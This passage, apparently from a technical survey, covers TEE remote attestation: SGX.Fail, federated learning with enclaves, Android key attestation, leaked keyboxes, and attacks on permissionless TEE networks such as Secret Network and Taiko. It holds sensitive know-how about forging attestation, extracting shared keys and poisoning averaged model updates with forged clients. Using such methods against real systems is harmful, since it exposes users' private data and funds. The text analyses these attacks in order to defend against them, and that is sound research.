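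TrustMee, their alternative, runs each platform's verification code in a sandbox and includes that code's hash in the result. In tests, this added less than 3 milliseconds for SEV-SNP when the host accelerated the cryptography. The sandbox stops faulty verification code from taking over the verifier, but the code can still give a wrong answer about its own platform, so relying parties also need reference values for it.

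### SGX.Fail: vulnerable machines that stayed trusted

*SGX.Fail* (van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, 2022) examined the period between the discovery of a flaw and verifiers' rejection of the affected machines. It covered six serious SGX flaws and six motherboard makers. After a flaw became public, the makers took about 52 days to offer an update for half of their products. Owners then had to install it, usually by hand.

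ÆPIC Leak shows the consequences. SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, the team's website, gives the dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 December 2021 | Researchers tell Intel about the flaw |
| 9 August 2022 | The flaw becomes public |
| 4 October 2022 | Secret Network stops registering new machines |
| 29 November 2022 | Intel begins to withdraw trust from unpatched machines |
| January 2023 | Intel's planned date for popular servers and desktops |
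| 7 March 2023 | Intel's original date for withdrawing trust |

Secret Network is a blockchain that keeps transactions private by processing them in SGX enclaves. Every enclave held the same master secret. The team bought a vulnerable machine, registered it by following the network's ordinary instructions, and extracted the secret, which could decrypt every private transaction since the chain began. When the team warned the developers on 1 October, 53 days after the flaw became public, Intel's service still accepted the machine. The network stopped registrations three days later, but anyone who had already joined with a vulnerable machine could still extract the secret later.

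The developers estimated that 4% of the nodes registered before the freeze were potentially vulnerable. The estimate doesn't include attackers who took care to leave no trace on the blockchain.

PowerDVD, a program for playing protected Blu-ray discs, failed because it accepted old machines that Intel's service had correctly labelled as out of date. If it had rejected them, its maker would have had to ask customers to update their BIOS before watching a film. The researchers extracted an attestation key from an unpatched computer, ran PowerDVD's enclave outside SGX and received the keys for decrypting discs.

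Secret Network's developers could have protected users by blocking affected processors as soon as the flaw was public, without waiting for Intel to change its label. The researchers suggest automatically freezing registration when such a flaw is announced. This temporarily inconveniences honest operators, but a network whose machines all hold the same secret can't undo a leak.

### Trusting a hosted verifier

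Many customers never examine an attestation report themselves and instead rely on a verification service's signed token. Spina and colleagues want each result to identify any intermediary between the chip and the customer. The customer may check the chip's certificates directly, or rely on a service run by the cloud provider or the chip maker. One server can combine these arrangements, for example when the customer checks the CPU directly but relies on NVIDIA's service for the GPU.

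The draft doesn't rank these options and leaves the choice to each customer's policy. That is reasonable for a company that already trusts its cloud provider and mainly wants protection from other tenants, but much less so for a customer who bought confidential computing to keep the provider out. A provider that controls the verifier's signing key can issue a valid token for any machine, including one without a TEE.

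Some customers aren't allowed to accept that risk. Eisoldt and colleagues cite gematik, a German certification body whose rules for electronic patient records require technical barriers that keep infrastructure providers from accessing cryptographic keys and user profiles. Relying on the provider's own verifier doesn't serve the purpose of such a rule.

The verifier can run in a TEE, as NVIDIA's does, which limits what its operator can change. Customers then have to check the verifier's own report without using that verifier, and match the report's measurement to source code that someone has inspected. They can avoid this by running an open-source verifier on a computer they control, if they can get the original report from their cloud. On Azure this takes a lot of work, because they have to check both Intel's and Microsoft's certificates and replay the virtual TPM's log of what the machine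 loaded.

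## Attestation in federated learning

In federated learning, many devices train one model together without pooling their raw data. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google did this with Android phones. In a given period, tens of thousands of phones might report that they were idle, charging and on an unmetered network. The server picked a few hundred and sent each the current model. Each phone trained its copy on local data, such as what its owner had typed, and sent back a list of numbers, called an update, that described how the copy had changed. The server averaged the updates, applied the result to the model and started another round.

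Attestation can help the phone's owner and the operator trust each other. An update can reveal private data, so the owner wants to know that nobody will inspect it individually. This requires the server to attest to the phones. The operator wants to know that the updates come from honest training, because a hostile phone could damage the model by sending arbitrary numbers. The phones therefore have to attest to the server as well.

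### What a phone checks before it uploads

Google's earlier system could hide individual updates with secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only their sum. A dishonest operator can get around this with fake phones. If 99 of 100 participants are fake and all send zero, the sum is the real user's update.

Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024) proposed running the server's part of the work in TEEs and protecting the results with differential privacy in *Confidential Federated Computations*. Differential privacy limits how much one participant can change a result and adds enough random noise to hide that change. It protects a real user even if every other participant is fake, but only if the server applies it. Google now uses the design in production on AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) describe the version for usage statistics in *Toward provably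 private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, and Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe the version for training models in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*.

At the centre is a key management service, a group of TEEs that hold the decryption keys for everything the phones upload. A training job goes through these steps:

1. The job's author writes an access policy, which contains the job's complete Python program and the hashes of the software allowed to run it. Google signs the policy and publishes it in a public log.
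2. A phone fetches the policy, a public key from the key service and the service's attestation report.
3. The phone checks that the report is genuine, that the attested service vouches for the key, and that both the service's software and the policy are in the log.
4. The phone encrypts its data, ties the ciphertext to the policy and uploads it to ordinary storage.
5. Later, a TEE that wants to process the data sends its own report to the key service. The service gives it the decryption key only if its software matches the policy.
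6. This "root" TEE runs the program. It can share the work with other TEEs after checking their reports.

The phone therefore checks only one service, however many machines will process its data. Those machines don't have to be running yet when the phone uploads the data.

The phone doesn't check whether the policy is a good one, so outsiders have to read the log and object if a policy allows too much. Some parts of the program can stay secret, such as a function that processes each user's data separately, because differential privacy limits that user's influence on the result whatever the function does.

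Careful readers are needed because a single step without noise can leak data even if everything else is correct. Google's system sometimes sets its limit on contributions by finding the 83rd percentile of the number of categories in each upload, and Cheu and colleagues describe how computing that percentile exactly would leak data. Suppose an operator wants to know whether Alice's data falls into one ordinary category or also into an embarrassing one. The operator could mix her upload with 82 fake uploads that have one category and 17 that have two. When the 100 values are sorted from lowest to highest, the 83rd is 1 if Alice has one category and 2 if she has both. Google's system avoids this by adding noise to the percentile as well.

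### A training run that fails at round 206

Noise protects a result only if the operator can't get the same result repeatedly with fresh noise. Averaging *r* of these noisy results shrinks the typical noise by a factor of √*r*, so averaging 100 leaves a tenth of it. An operator could try to collect extra results by crashing the program and restarting it from an old state, which is the rollback attack described earlier.

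To prevent this, the key service keeps a record of each job's progress. The root TEE can release an unencrypted result only if it updates this record in the same operation. The service stores the record in the same memory as the decryption keys and replicates both across its TEEs using Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of a database in agreement. An operator who restarts all the TEEs to erase the record also erases the keys, which makes the uploads unreadable.

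Daly and colleagues illustrate the rule with a program that trains for 1,000 rounds, saves its progress after every round and releases a noisy copy of the model after every tenth. Suppose its root TEE crashes in the middle of round 206. The last release came after round 200, so a replacement TEE will resume only from progress saved after one of rounds 200 to 205. If it went back to round 195, the program would repeat round 200 and release a second version of that model with different noise.

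The key service also erases keys after an expiry date, but it has to rely on the operator's clock. If the clock is slow, new keys look expired and phones won't upload data. If it is fast, new keys aren't valid yet and the service erases existing ones too early. This gives the operator a reason to set the clock correctly while collecting data. However, Eichner and colleagues acknowledge that an operator could give the service old times after collection and keep the data readable for longer than promised.

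### From updates to raw data

Phones in Google's new training system upload their training data in encrypted form, and the TEEs compute the updates that phones used to compute. This reverses the original idea of federated learning, that raw data never leaves the device. Google proposed a new definition in 2024 that requires clients to keep control over their data but doesn't specify where the computation happens.

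For a Japanese keyboard model, the old system ran 3,000 rounds in 38 days and used data from 24% of the available phones (8.5 million of 35.5 million). Many of the others never received a task, and some were interrupted before finishing. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. It could also spread out each phone's contributions evenly, which reduces the noise needed for the same privacy.

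Google then tested an English model on live keyboards, with 3.5 million phones in each group. The new model matched the existing one on typing speed and used a third as much privacy budget, a measure of how much a model may reveal about any one phone. Training took three weeks instead of two months. The largest models trained this way have had 10 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

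### Meta's PAPAYA

Meta's PAPAYA keeps the training on the phone and sends very little to the TEE. It hides each update with a mask, as Huba, Nguyen and colleagues describe in *Papaya* (2021). The phone first checks the attestation report of an Intel SGX enclave, including the hash of its code and the settings it started with. The phone then picks a random 16-byte seed and expands it into a mask, a list of random numbers as long as the update. It adds the mask to the update and sends the result to an ordinary server. The enclave receives only the encrypted seed. Once enough phones have reported, the enclave rebuilds the masks from the seeds and releases their total, which the server subtracts from the sum of the masked updates.

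Suppose three phones have the updates 4, 7 and 1 and choose the masks 90, 35 and 62. All sums keep only the last two digits. The server receives 94, 42 and 63, which add up to 99. The enclave adds the masks and gets 87. The server subtracts 87 from 99 and gets 12, the sum of the three updates, without seeing any of them.

Sending whole updates to the enclave would have been simpler but slower. For a 20 MB model and 1,000 phones, Huba and colleagues estimate that just moving the data into the enclave would take 6.5 seconds, whereas the 1,000 seeds sent instead take up 16 KB in total.

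Meta also has a version for statistics, which doesn't use masks. Srinivas, Cormode and colleagues tested it on nearly 100 million Android phones (*Federated Analytics in Practice*, 2024). Each phone summarises its own data and encrypts the summary for an enclave. The enclave decrypts each summary, holds it in plaintext only long enough to add it to a running total, and then discards it.

### What a forged server report would expose

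All of these systems depend on the TEE's reports being true. Huba and colleagues assume that forging a report that passes Intel's checks is infeasible. Cheu and colleagues assume that the hardware manufacturer and the operator are independent and don't collude. Eichner and colleagues exclude physical attacks, side channels and flaws in the processor. They considered physical attacks very sophisticated, which was a more reasonable view before WireTap and TEE.fail. But *Private Computation Space* (2026), which describes a federated learning system for agriculture, still treats signed reports as unforgeable, although it appeared almost a year after TEE.fail.

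An attacker with a forged report could pose as the key service in Google's system and get phones to encrypt new uploads to the attacker's key. The attacker could also pose as the root TEE and get the real key service to release the keys to data already in storage. The public log wouldn't reveal either attack, because the forged report would name software that is in the log. Differential privacy wouldn't protect the data either, because the attacker would read it before the program added noise.

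| System | What the phone sends | What a forged server report could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Google's training system | Encrypted training data | The training data |
| PAPAYA for training | A masked update and an encrypted seed | Individual updates, if the attacker also has the masked ones |
| PAPAYA for statistics | An encrypted summary | Individual summaries |

A forgery would therefore do the most damage in Google's system. Updates can also reveal private data, but an attacker has to reconstruct the data from them.

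Eichner and colleagues argue that privacy fails only if the TEE breaks and someone in the operator's position exploits it. This improves on trusting the operator alone, because an outsider with a stolen attestation key couldn't easily put a false report in front of Google's phones or reach its stored uploads. But the two conditions aren't independent when the operator owns the servers, because it then has the physical access that many of these forgeries require. Eichner and colleagues suggest combining TEEs with secure multiparty computation, which splits data among several parties so that no single one can read it. The data would then have a second protection if a TEE failed.

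### Sentinel: attesting the training itself

The server, in turn, cannot reliably tell which phones are sending harmful updates. It can reject updates that look very different from the rest, but it may also reject an honest update from someone who writes in an unusual dialect, and a careful attacker can make a harmful update look ordinary.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*, propose checking how the client produced its update. Their system, Sentinel, adds recording instructions to the training program. A recorder in the client's TEE, such as Arm's TrustZone, then keeps one record of the program's control flow (its jumps, function calls, returns and branches) and another of its critical variables. Settings such as the learning rate must stay unchanged, as must the dataset once loaded. The weights,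 gradients and loss may change, but only through the proper steps of training.

At the start of each round, the server sends a fresh challenge *c*. At the end, the TEE signs

σ = Sign_sk(H(*F*, *V*, *u*, *c*))

Here *F* is the control-flow record, *V* is the record of the variables and *u* is the update. The server checks the signature and the challenge, compares both records with what the program should have done, and averages only the updates that pass. The challenge lets the server reject old reports. A client can't attach a different update to a good record, because the signature covers both.

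Zhang and colleagues tested Sentinel with 100 clients over 30 rounds on two collections of small images. Some attacks redirected the program to a malicious training routine, and others replaced the finished update. Both aimed to plant a backdoor, so that the model would misclassify any image containing a certain trigger. With plain averaging, the backdoor worked on between 8% and 71% of the trigger images. With Sentinel it never worked. The team measured the overhead on three Raspberry Pi boards:

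| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Extra training time | 8.7% to 20% |
| Extra memory | Under 1% |
| Size of the records | 2 to 119 KB |
| Time for the server to check them | Under 7 milliseconds |

These figures are for one pass over at most 256 training samples. The records for the larger models grew roughly in proportion to the number of samples, so a client with 100,000 samples might have to send tens of megabytes per pass unless it can summarise the records.

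The perfect score is also less surprising than it looks, because both types of attack break the rules that Sentinel checks. In other tests, the attackers only tried to make the model less accurate. Zhang and colleagues write that Sentinel achieved the highest accuracy in these tests, but they report one test on CIFAR-10 images in which taking the median of the updates gave 68.5% accuracy, against 67.2% for Sentinel.

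Sentinel's threat model excludes physical attacks and assumes that the TEE, the recording instructions and the privileged code that enforces them can be trusted. These assumptions suit its main scenario, in which an enemy hacks military devices over a network, but they suit ordinary federated learning less well, because a hostile participant usually owns the device and has physical access to it. The server also has to match each signature to an individual update, which conflicts with hiding those updates from the server's operator. Running the server's checks in a TEE could allow both.

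### Can Sentinel detect false training data?

Zhang and colleagues say that Sentinel mitigates data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data. It does so if malware changes the data during training, but not if the data was corrupted before the program started. For example, a client's owner could label 500 photos of stop signs as speed limit signs and save them in advance. The program would load the photos, leave them unchanged and train on them correctly. Both records would be flawless, and the TEE would sign an accurate report even though the update was harmful.

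To catch this, the server would need evidence about where the data came from. *End-to-End Verifiable Decentralized Federated Learning* (2024) provides this for sensors. A certificate authority signs each sensor's public key, and the sensor is then registered on a blockchain with a cryptographic proof that it has a valid certificate, without revealing the certificate. The system can then check that training data came from a registered sensor, but it can't detect whether someone manipulated what the sensor measured, for example by heating a thermometer. The problem is harder for typed text, because no certificate can show that a person meant what they typed.

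In 2019, Bonawitz and colleagues used Android's attestation to keep out fake devices and modified apps, but noted that a "content farm" could still steer the model with many uncompromised phones. They left that problem unsolved.

### What an Android phone can attest

Phones usually can't produce attestation reports like those from Intel and AMD servers. Eichner and colleagues explain that suitable TEEs aren't widely available on phones, and that the training code has to run inside apps that may be proprietary. Android offers two narrower kinds of evidence instead.

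In key attestation, an app creates a key pair in the phone's secure hardware and receives a certificate chain that leads to Google's root certificate. The last certificate states where the private key is and what the phone may use it for. The key can be in the main processor's TEE or in StrongBox, a separate tamper-resistant chip that *Aegon* (2026) rates as more secure. Android Developers' *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* tells verifiers to check the chain and compare the certificate's contents with the values they expect. App developers have been slow to adopt the feature. *KeyDroid* (2025), a survey of Android apps, found that only 0.98% of keys came with a certificate chain of this kind.

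With Play Integrity, Google signs a verdict on whether the phone is a certified model with a locked bootloader, an unmodified system and recent security patches, and whether the app matches the version in Google's store. *I-HITL* (2026) ties both kinds of evidence to the same challenge from the service, which makes it harder to combine evidence from two different occasions. Microsoft's *Project Florida* (2023), a platform for federated learning, uses Play Integrity verdicts to decide which Android phones can join training.

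Neither kind of evidence covers the training itself. An attacker who breaks into the phone's operating system after startup may not be able to copy the key, but can still use the secure hardware to sign data with it. *The Android Platform Security Model (2023)*, first published in 2019, describes this danger and a remedy, which is to have the hardware sign only after the user enters a PIN or presses a button. That works for a bank transfer but not for federated learning, which typically runs while the phone is charging and its owner is asleep.

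### Leaked keys and shared keys

Phone makers traditionally installed attestation keys in the factory, using a file called a keybox. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* explains that the file is normally encrypted so that only one phone's secure hardware can open it. But test software often accepts unencrypted keyboxes too. If a manufacturer or supplier puts an unencrypted keybox in a phone that is sold, anyone who extracts the file can load the key into other devices. Google forbids selling phones with unencrypted keyboxes but can't fully automate the check, so it relies partly on audits and manufacturers' assurances. Its public revocation list includes the serial numbers of many certificates whose keys have leaked.

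A key leaked from a phone can do more damage than one leaked from a server. A server's certificate identifies a single chip, but a whole batch of Android phones shares a factory key, because a unique key would let apps track the phone. A thief who has this key can imitate any number of phones, and a verifier can't tell them from honest phones in the same batch. If Google revokes the key, the honest phones fail attestation too.

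A-SIT Plus expects leaked keys to have little effect on most services, except those that use attestation to decide which devices to admit. Federated learning is one of these. Community reports say that openly traded keys are often revoked within days or a couple of weeks. Licel's *The Device Passes Attestation. The Attacker Says Thanks* (2026) suggests a longer delay. The company says it spots misused keys two months earlier on average, though it sells this information and benefits if the gap looks large. Both accounts could be right, since a key that its thief uses quietly should last longer than one on public sale. Even a week might be enough to attack federated learning, since Google collected the data for its Japanese model in about six days.

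Google's long-term solution is remote key provisioning. The factory records only a public key, and the matching private key never leaves the phone. Google later uses the public key to recognise the phone and sends it short-lived certificates over the internet. Android Police points out that a phone can recover after a security flaw, because Google can revoke these certificates and issue new ones once the owner has installed the fix.

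Android 12 introduced remote provisioning. XDA Developers' *Google’s Remote Key Provisioning will be mandated in Android 13* reported that Android 13 would require it, but the requirement came only with Android 15. Bayton's *What is the key attestation root certificate change in 2026?* reports that phones with remote provisioning have used a new Google root certificate exclusively since 10 April 2026.

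A server could now keep out leaked factory keys by accepting only the new root, but this would also exclude many older phones. Excluding a group of phones can make the model worse for their owners. When Huba and colleagues dropped the slowest phones from training, perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next word, rose by 53% for the phones with the most data.

Alternatively, an app can store a phone's own key on the first visit and require the same key afterwards. GrapheneOS's *Attestation compatibility guide* recommends this method, called pinning, because security then depends on one phone's hardware instead of on every manufacturer keeping its keys secret. But the server must recognise returning phones, and Google wanted participants in federated learning to stay anonymous. Pinning also doesn't help on the first visit, when a forged phone could register its own key.

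### How much one forged client can do

Suppose the server takes a plain average of 100 updates, with no limit on their size:

mean = (u_1 + u_2 + … + u_100) / 100

One forged client can set this mean to any value *a* if it knows the sum *S* of the other 99 updates. It sends

u_100 = 100*a* − *S*

For a single weight in the model, say the 99 honest updates average 0.02, so *S* = 1.98. An attacker who wants a mean of −0.5 sends −50 − 1.98 = −51.98, which cancels the honest updates and brings the total to −50. The attacker doesn't need to know *S* exactly, because an error in the guess moves the mean by only a hundredth of that error.

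Some systems, such as PAPAYA, give more weight to clients that trained on more examples. A forged client that could falsify this count would gain influence without sending an unusually large update.

The standard defence is to limit the size, or norm, of each update. The norm ‖*u*‖ is the length of the update as a vector. If it exceeds a limit *C*, the server shrinks the whole update to fit:

clip(*u*) = *u* · min(1, *C*/‖*u*‖)

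If *m* of the *n* clients are forged, each can add at most *C* to the sum, so together they can shift the mean by at most

*mC*/*n*

compared with sending zeros. Compared with honest updates in their place, the greatest possible shift is 2*mC*/*n*, because an honest update might have pointed the other way with full length.

With *C* = 0.1 in the example, the forged client can send no less than −0.1. The mean becomes (1.98 − 0.1)/100 = 0.0188, close to the honest value of 0.02. But the limit applies to each client, so the attacker can add more clients. With 17 forged clients and 83 honest ones, the sum is 83 × 0.02 − 17 × 0.1 = −0.04, and the model moves in the wrong direction. The attacker can also repeat a small shift in every round, and a backdoor may need a much smaller shift than the one needed to reverse the model's direction.

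Clipping therefore limits *C*, and attestation is supposed to limit *m*. A leaked batch key removes the limit on *m*, at least until someone notices the leak. In a collection with 17.8 million honest uploads, the attacker in this example would need about 3.6 million fake ones to make up a sixth of the total. The fake uploads could all use one leaked key, but such a surge from a single batch of phones should be easy to spot if the server counts uploads by certificate.

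The server also needs access to an update to clip it. In PAPAYA's training system, the ordinary server receives only masked numbers and the enclave receives only seeds, so neither can measure an individual update. The phone would have to do the clipping, and a forged phone can skip it. In Google's new system, the TEE computes each update from the uploaded data and can clip it before adding it to the others, so a forged phone can submit false data but can't choose the size of its update.

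## Networks that admit any machine with a valid report

A blockchain is a record that many independent computers, called nodes, maintain together. No company runs it, so nobody vets new nodes the way Google chooses the servers in its data centres. An ordinary blockchain can work without vetting because nodes can check each other's work by repeating every calculation. To do this, every node must see all the data, which makes the blockchain unsuitable for anything private, such as medical records or prompts sent to an AI model.

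Some networks let a stranger's server join if it presents a valid attestation report showing that it runs approved software in a TEE. The server then receives keys, private data or paid AI work. In theory it doesn't matter who owns the server, because the owner can't see what it is processing. Secret Network, the private blockchain in the SGX.Fail study, worked this way. According to its documentation page *Network level*, a node needed only a genuine enclave to get the network's private key, which gave attackers a larger target.

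The weakness is that anyone can buy a server, join the network and attack the server in private with a cheap interposer.

Some AI networks have even less hardware protection. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* (the post by Ritual's employee) describes Darkbloom, an Eigen Labs project that runs AI models on strangers' Macs. Apple's security chip holds the keys and Apple attests to the device, but only the operating system's defences stop the Mac's owner from accessing the data. The post rates this protection about as strong as a hardened Linux container, a much weaker barrier than encrypted memory.

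### Attacks on named networks

Secret Network's validators, the nodes that process its transactions, all hold the same master key in their enclaves. In 2022 researchers extracted that key from a machine they had registered on the live network. The Block's *Secret Network says it resolved risk from Intel hardware vulnerability* (2022) reported the network's assurance that it had dealt with the problem, but the network had dealt only with the vulnerable chips and kept the shared key.

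Three years later, the WireTap team used a forged report to join Secret's test network and received the seed from which its nodes derive their keys. The researchers told Secret Network that they had taken nothing from the live network. In TEE.fail, Chuang, Seto and colleagues got the master key without a forged report, by extracting a Secret node's private key from its enclave on a machine they controlled.

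BuilderNet, which uses TDX, helps decide which transactions go into Ethereum's next block and in what order. Someone who can see a large purchase before it goes through can buy first and sell at the higher price, which is called front-running. BuilderNet's TEEs are supposed to hide pending transactions from the machines' operators. Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed on a non-production copy that a dishonest operator could extract configuration secrets and front-run without detection. The live system processes millions of dollars a month and admits only approved operators. A stranger couldn't have joined it with a forged report, but an approved operator could have carried out the attack.

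The forgery that defeated two AI applications on Phala's dstack works against every other application that relies on dstack for its attestation.

Automata makes smart contracts (programs stored on a blockchain) that check attestation reports for other projects. It describes them as a universal registry that any application can query. According to a Ritual employee, they run on 11 live blockchains. On a test network, Automata's contract accepted a TDX report forged by the TEE.fail team.

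The TEE.fail paper names three projects that lose their guarantees because they depend on Automata: ElizaOS, a framework for AI agents, and the blockchain projects Espresso and Puffer UniFi. The researchers didn't attack these projects directly. Several of Automata's users add checks of their own, including lists of approved measurements, restrictions on internet addresses and financial penalties. A forger can get past a list of measurements by copying an approved one into the report. The address restrictions and penalties might help, because they don't depend on the report being true.

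| Target | What the researchers achieved | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Secret Network, 2022 | Extracted the master key | Live network |
| Secret Network, WireTap | Received the seed after joining with a forged report | Test network |
| Secret Network, TEE.fail | Obtained the master key through a node's own private key | Laboratory machine |
| BuilderNet | Extracted secrets and showed how to front-run | Non-production copy |
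| dstack and two AI applications | Passed CPU and GPU attestation without TEE protection | Laboratory machines |
| Automata | Got a forged report accepted | Test network |

The WireTap team also extracted sensitive data from Phala, Crust and IntegriTEE.

### Why secrecy and correctness scale in opposite ways

Suppose *n* machines each hold a complete copy of a secret, and an attacker has a probability *p* of breaking into any one of them, independently of the others. The secret stays safe only if every machine does, so

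P(leak) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Correct results work the other way round. If *k* machines run the same calculation and the network compares their answers, a wrong answer goes unnoticed only if the attacker controls all of them:

P(unnoticed error) = p^k

With *p* = 1%, the two probabilities move apart quickly:

| Machines | Chance that the secret leaks | Chance that an error goes unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
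| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 3% | 1 in 1 million |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1 in 10^20 |
| 100 | 63% | 1 in 10^200 |

Detecting an error is easier than correcting it. If three machines disagree and the network accepts the majority answer, an attacker needs to control only two of them to choose the result. The chance that the attacker controls at least two is 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or about 0.03%, which is still far lower than the risk of relying on one machine.

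Secret Network said that WireTap threatened only the privacy of its data, not anyone's funds. This is probably because many validators process each transaction, so one dishonest validator can't change a balance alone. However, a single dishonest validator can leak the master key.

The 1% figure is optimistic for an open network, because an attacker can join with their own machine instead of breaking into someone else's. If the network gives every member the secret, it leaks as soon as one capable attacker thinks it is worth the price of a server.

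An attacker who joins the network can also undermine checks that compare results from different machines. If an attacker adds 300 machines to a network of 100 honest ones, the attacker controls 75% of the total. A job assigned to three machines at random then goes entirely to the attacker about 42% of the time. The attacker could create all 300 identities with one stolen attestation key unless the network checks chip IDs and admits each chip only once.

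### When one flaw affects every chip

The formulas also assume that break-ins are independent, but machines with the same processor have the same flaws. In the extreme case, where the attacker can break into either all of the machines or none, both probabilities are *p*, however many machines there are.

A more realistic case lies between the two. Let *c* be the chance that an attacker can use a common flaw to control every machine at once. The chance of an unnoticed error becomes

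c + (1 − c)p^k

With *c* = 0.1%, *p* = 1% and three machines, this probability is about 0.1%, a thousand times the earlier figure. Adding machines can't bring it below *c*. The chance of a leak from 100 machines hardly changes, because it was already 63%. Common flaws therefore weaken the protection from replication much more than they increase the chance of a leak.

Intel lists several Xeon generations as affected by TEE.fail, but the flaw doesn't give one attacker control of every machine, because someone has to attach an interposer to each server whose memory they want to read. Replicated calculations therefore stay fairly safe if the servers have different owners who don't work together. If the servers share a secret, however, a single dishonest owner can extract it.

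Mixing Intel and AMD machines reduces the danger from flaws that affect only one company's chips, such as Mior on AMD. It does little against interposers, because TEE.fail and DDRop work on both companies' chips.

Mixing vendors can make secrets less secure. If every machine holds the whole secret, an attacker can choose whichever type of machine is easier to break. Mixing vendors helps protect a secret only if the network splits it so that nobody can recover it from one type alone. Mixing also limits the choice of software and hardware, since developers have to support and audit two attestation systems.

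Legal orders can have a similar effect across vendors. Ritual's employee argues that if all nodes can see the confidential data, any government that can compel access to one node can get that data. Spreading the network over more countries then puts more governments in a position to do so.

### Splitting secrets and repeating work

One remedy is to give different groups of machines different keys. A network of 100 machines could divide them into 20 groups of five, each with its own key and its own customers. Each customer's secret then leaks with probability 1 − 0.99^5, or 4.9%, and one break-in reveals a twentieth of the data. This makes the network less reliable, because a group's data becomes unavailable if all five of its machines fail. The network also has to assign machines to groups at random, or an attacker could join the group whose data they want.

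Changing keys regularly limits how much data a stolen key can decrypt. Secret changed its seed in 2025 as a precaution, although it had no evidence that anyone except the researchers could have extracted it. But a blockchain keeps old ciphertext public forever, so a thief with the old key can still read anything encrypted under it. The network also has to remove untrustworthy machines before it distributes the new key, or they will receive that key too.

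Secret sharing divides a key among the machines so that any *t* of them can rebuild it, while fewer than *t* shares reveal nothing about it. In a small example with *t* = 2 and arithmetic modulo 23, the secret is 7 and the person setting it up picks a random number, 5. Machine *x* gets the share 7 + 5*x*, so the first three machines get 12, 17 and 22. The first two machines can subtract 12 from 17 to get 5, then subtract 5 from 12 to recover the secret, 7. The first machine's share alone doesn't rule out any secret, because for each possible secret some random number would give 12.

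With 100 machines and an independent 1% chance of a break-in at each, the threshold makes a large difference:

| Shares needed to rebuild the key | Chance that an attacker gets enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 5 | 0.34% |
| 10 | 0.000008% |

An attacker who can join with ten machines gets ten shares, however, so a high threshold doesn't remove the need to control admission.

Secret sharing protects a key in storage, but a machine that rebuilds the key to use it becomes a single point of failure. Secure multiparty computation (MPC) avoids this by letting the machines calculate on their shares without rebuilding the data. In common versions, each machine can add numbers by itself but must exchange messages with the others to multiply them. A calculation with 1,000 multiplications in a row, at 50 milliseconds per exchange, would spend 50 seconds waiting for messages. Spreading the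 machines around the world, which is usually the purpose of such a network, makes each exchange slower. MPC is practical for a small task like signing with a shared key, but large AI models need an enormous number of multiplications.

Repeating a calculation on three machines triples its price. If the input is private and each machine has a 1% chance of leaking it, using three also raises the chance of a leak to about 3%. GPUs working correctly can produce slightly different numbers from the same AI model and prompt, so the network has to decide how much disagreement to tolerate. An attacker may be able to hide a small change within that margin.

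Oasis, another privacy-focused blockchain, credits its layered defences with protecting it from WireTap and Battering RAM. That is the company's own account, but the general approach makes sense, since a network can survive a flaw in Intel's hardware if an attacker has to defeat several defences at once.

### A theft from a live network

On 22 June 2026, an attacker used a misleading attestation report to steal money from Taiko, a blockchain built on top of Ethereum, which processes transactions separately and sends the results to Ethereum. A bridge on Ethereum holds users' funds and releases them when it receives proof of a matching transaction on Taiko. Programs called provers, which run in SGX enclaves, sign these proofs, and anyone with a valid report could register a prover.

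BlockSec's *~$4.1M Lost* (2026) traces the theft to two mistakes. First, Taiko's developers had put the private key they used to sign their enclaves in a public GitHub repository. This is a software publisher's key, not a chip's attestation key. Second, the contract that verified reports didn't check whether an enclave was in debug mode.

The attacker used the leaked key to sign Taiko's own prover for use in debug mode. The prover's measurement and publisher still matched the approved values, so the contract registered it. Debug mode then let the attacker read the prover's private key from memory and sign proofs of transactions that had never happened, and the bridge paid out.

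BlockSec estimates the loss at about $1.7 million. CryptoSlate's *Crypto users told to pull funds after Ethereum L2 bridge failure* puts it at roughly $2.2 million after later updates from Taiko. Taiko expected to reimburse users from its treasury. The Block's *Ethereum Layer 2 Taiko halts block production following exploit* reports that Taiko stopped producing blocks after the attack.

The attacker didn't need an interposer or a processor flaw. OpenZeppelin, which audited Taiko's contracts, lists secure SGX hardware and an uncompromised attestation process among the system's assumptions. The hardware worked correctly here, and the report accurately recorded debug mode. A list of approved machines would have kept the attacker out despite both mistakes.

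Taiko's case is the clearest known theft through attestation on a live network. Secret Network's loss of $4.67 million that month was unrelated to attestation. Munene (2026), in *Secret Network Bridge Exploit Goes Undetected for Seven Days, Drains $4.67M*, attributes it to a faulty token contract.

Nobody has publicly confirmed a criminal use of WireTap or TEE.fail, but the theft of a decryption key would be harder to notice than the theft of money from Taiko, because copying a key removes nothing. SGX.Fail notes that nobody can know for certain whether anyone extracted Secret's master key before the researchers did in 2022.

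### Who can join now

The WireTap paper recommended that networks stop letting arbitrary machines become trusted nodes. Most networks seem to have reached the same conclusion. According to Ritual's employee, every network that published a response to the attacks either already had admission checks beyond a valid report or added some.

Secret Network changed its rules several times:

| Stage | Which new machines could join |
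|---|---|
| Before the 2025 attacks became public | Any with a genuine enclave |
| Version 1.22 | None |
| Version 1.23 | Microsoft Azure machines freely, others after approval |
| Version 1.25 | Also machines verified by Proof of Cloud, a registry of machines' locations |
| Version 1.27.2 | Only machines on an allowlist, including those on Azure |

Secret Network's *Semi-Permissioned Model* describes the stage when Azure machines were exempt. The exemption relied on Microsoft's signature to show that a machine was in a guarded data centre. According to *Upcoming Secret Network 1.26 Upgrade* (2026), the core developers withdrew their support on 1 September 2026 and a community group took over.

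Under the current rules in Secret Network's *Allowlist and machine replacement*, an operator proposes a machine's ID for the allowlist and deposits 5,000 SCRT, the network's currency. Members normally have seven days to vote. The ID comes from the identifier that Intel assigns to the platform, so an owner who resets the machine's keys gets a new ID that isn't on the list. With a blocklist, the same reset would let a banned machine back in.

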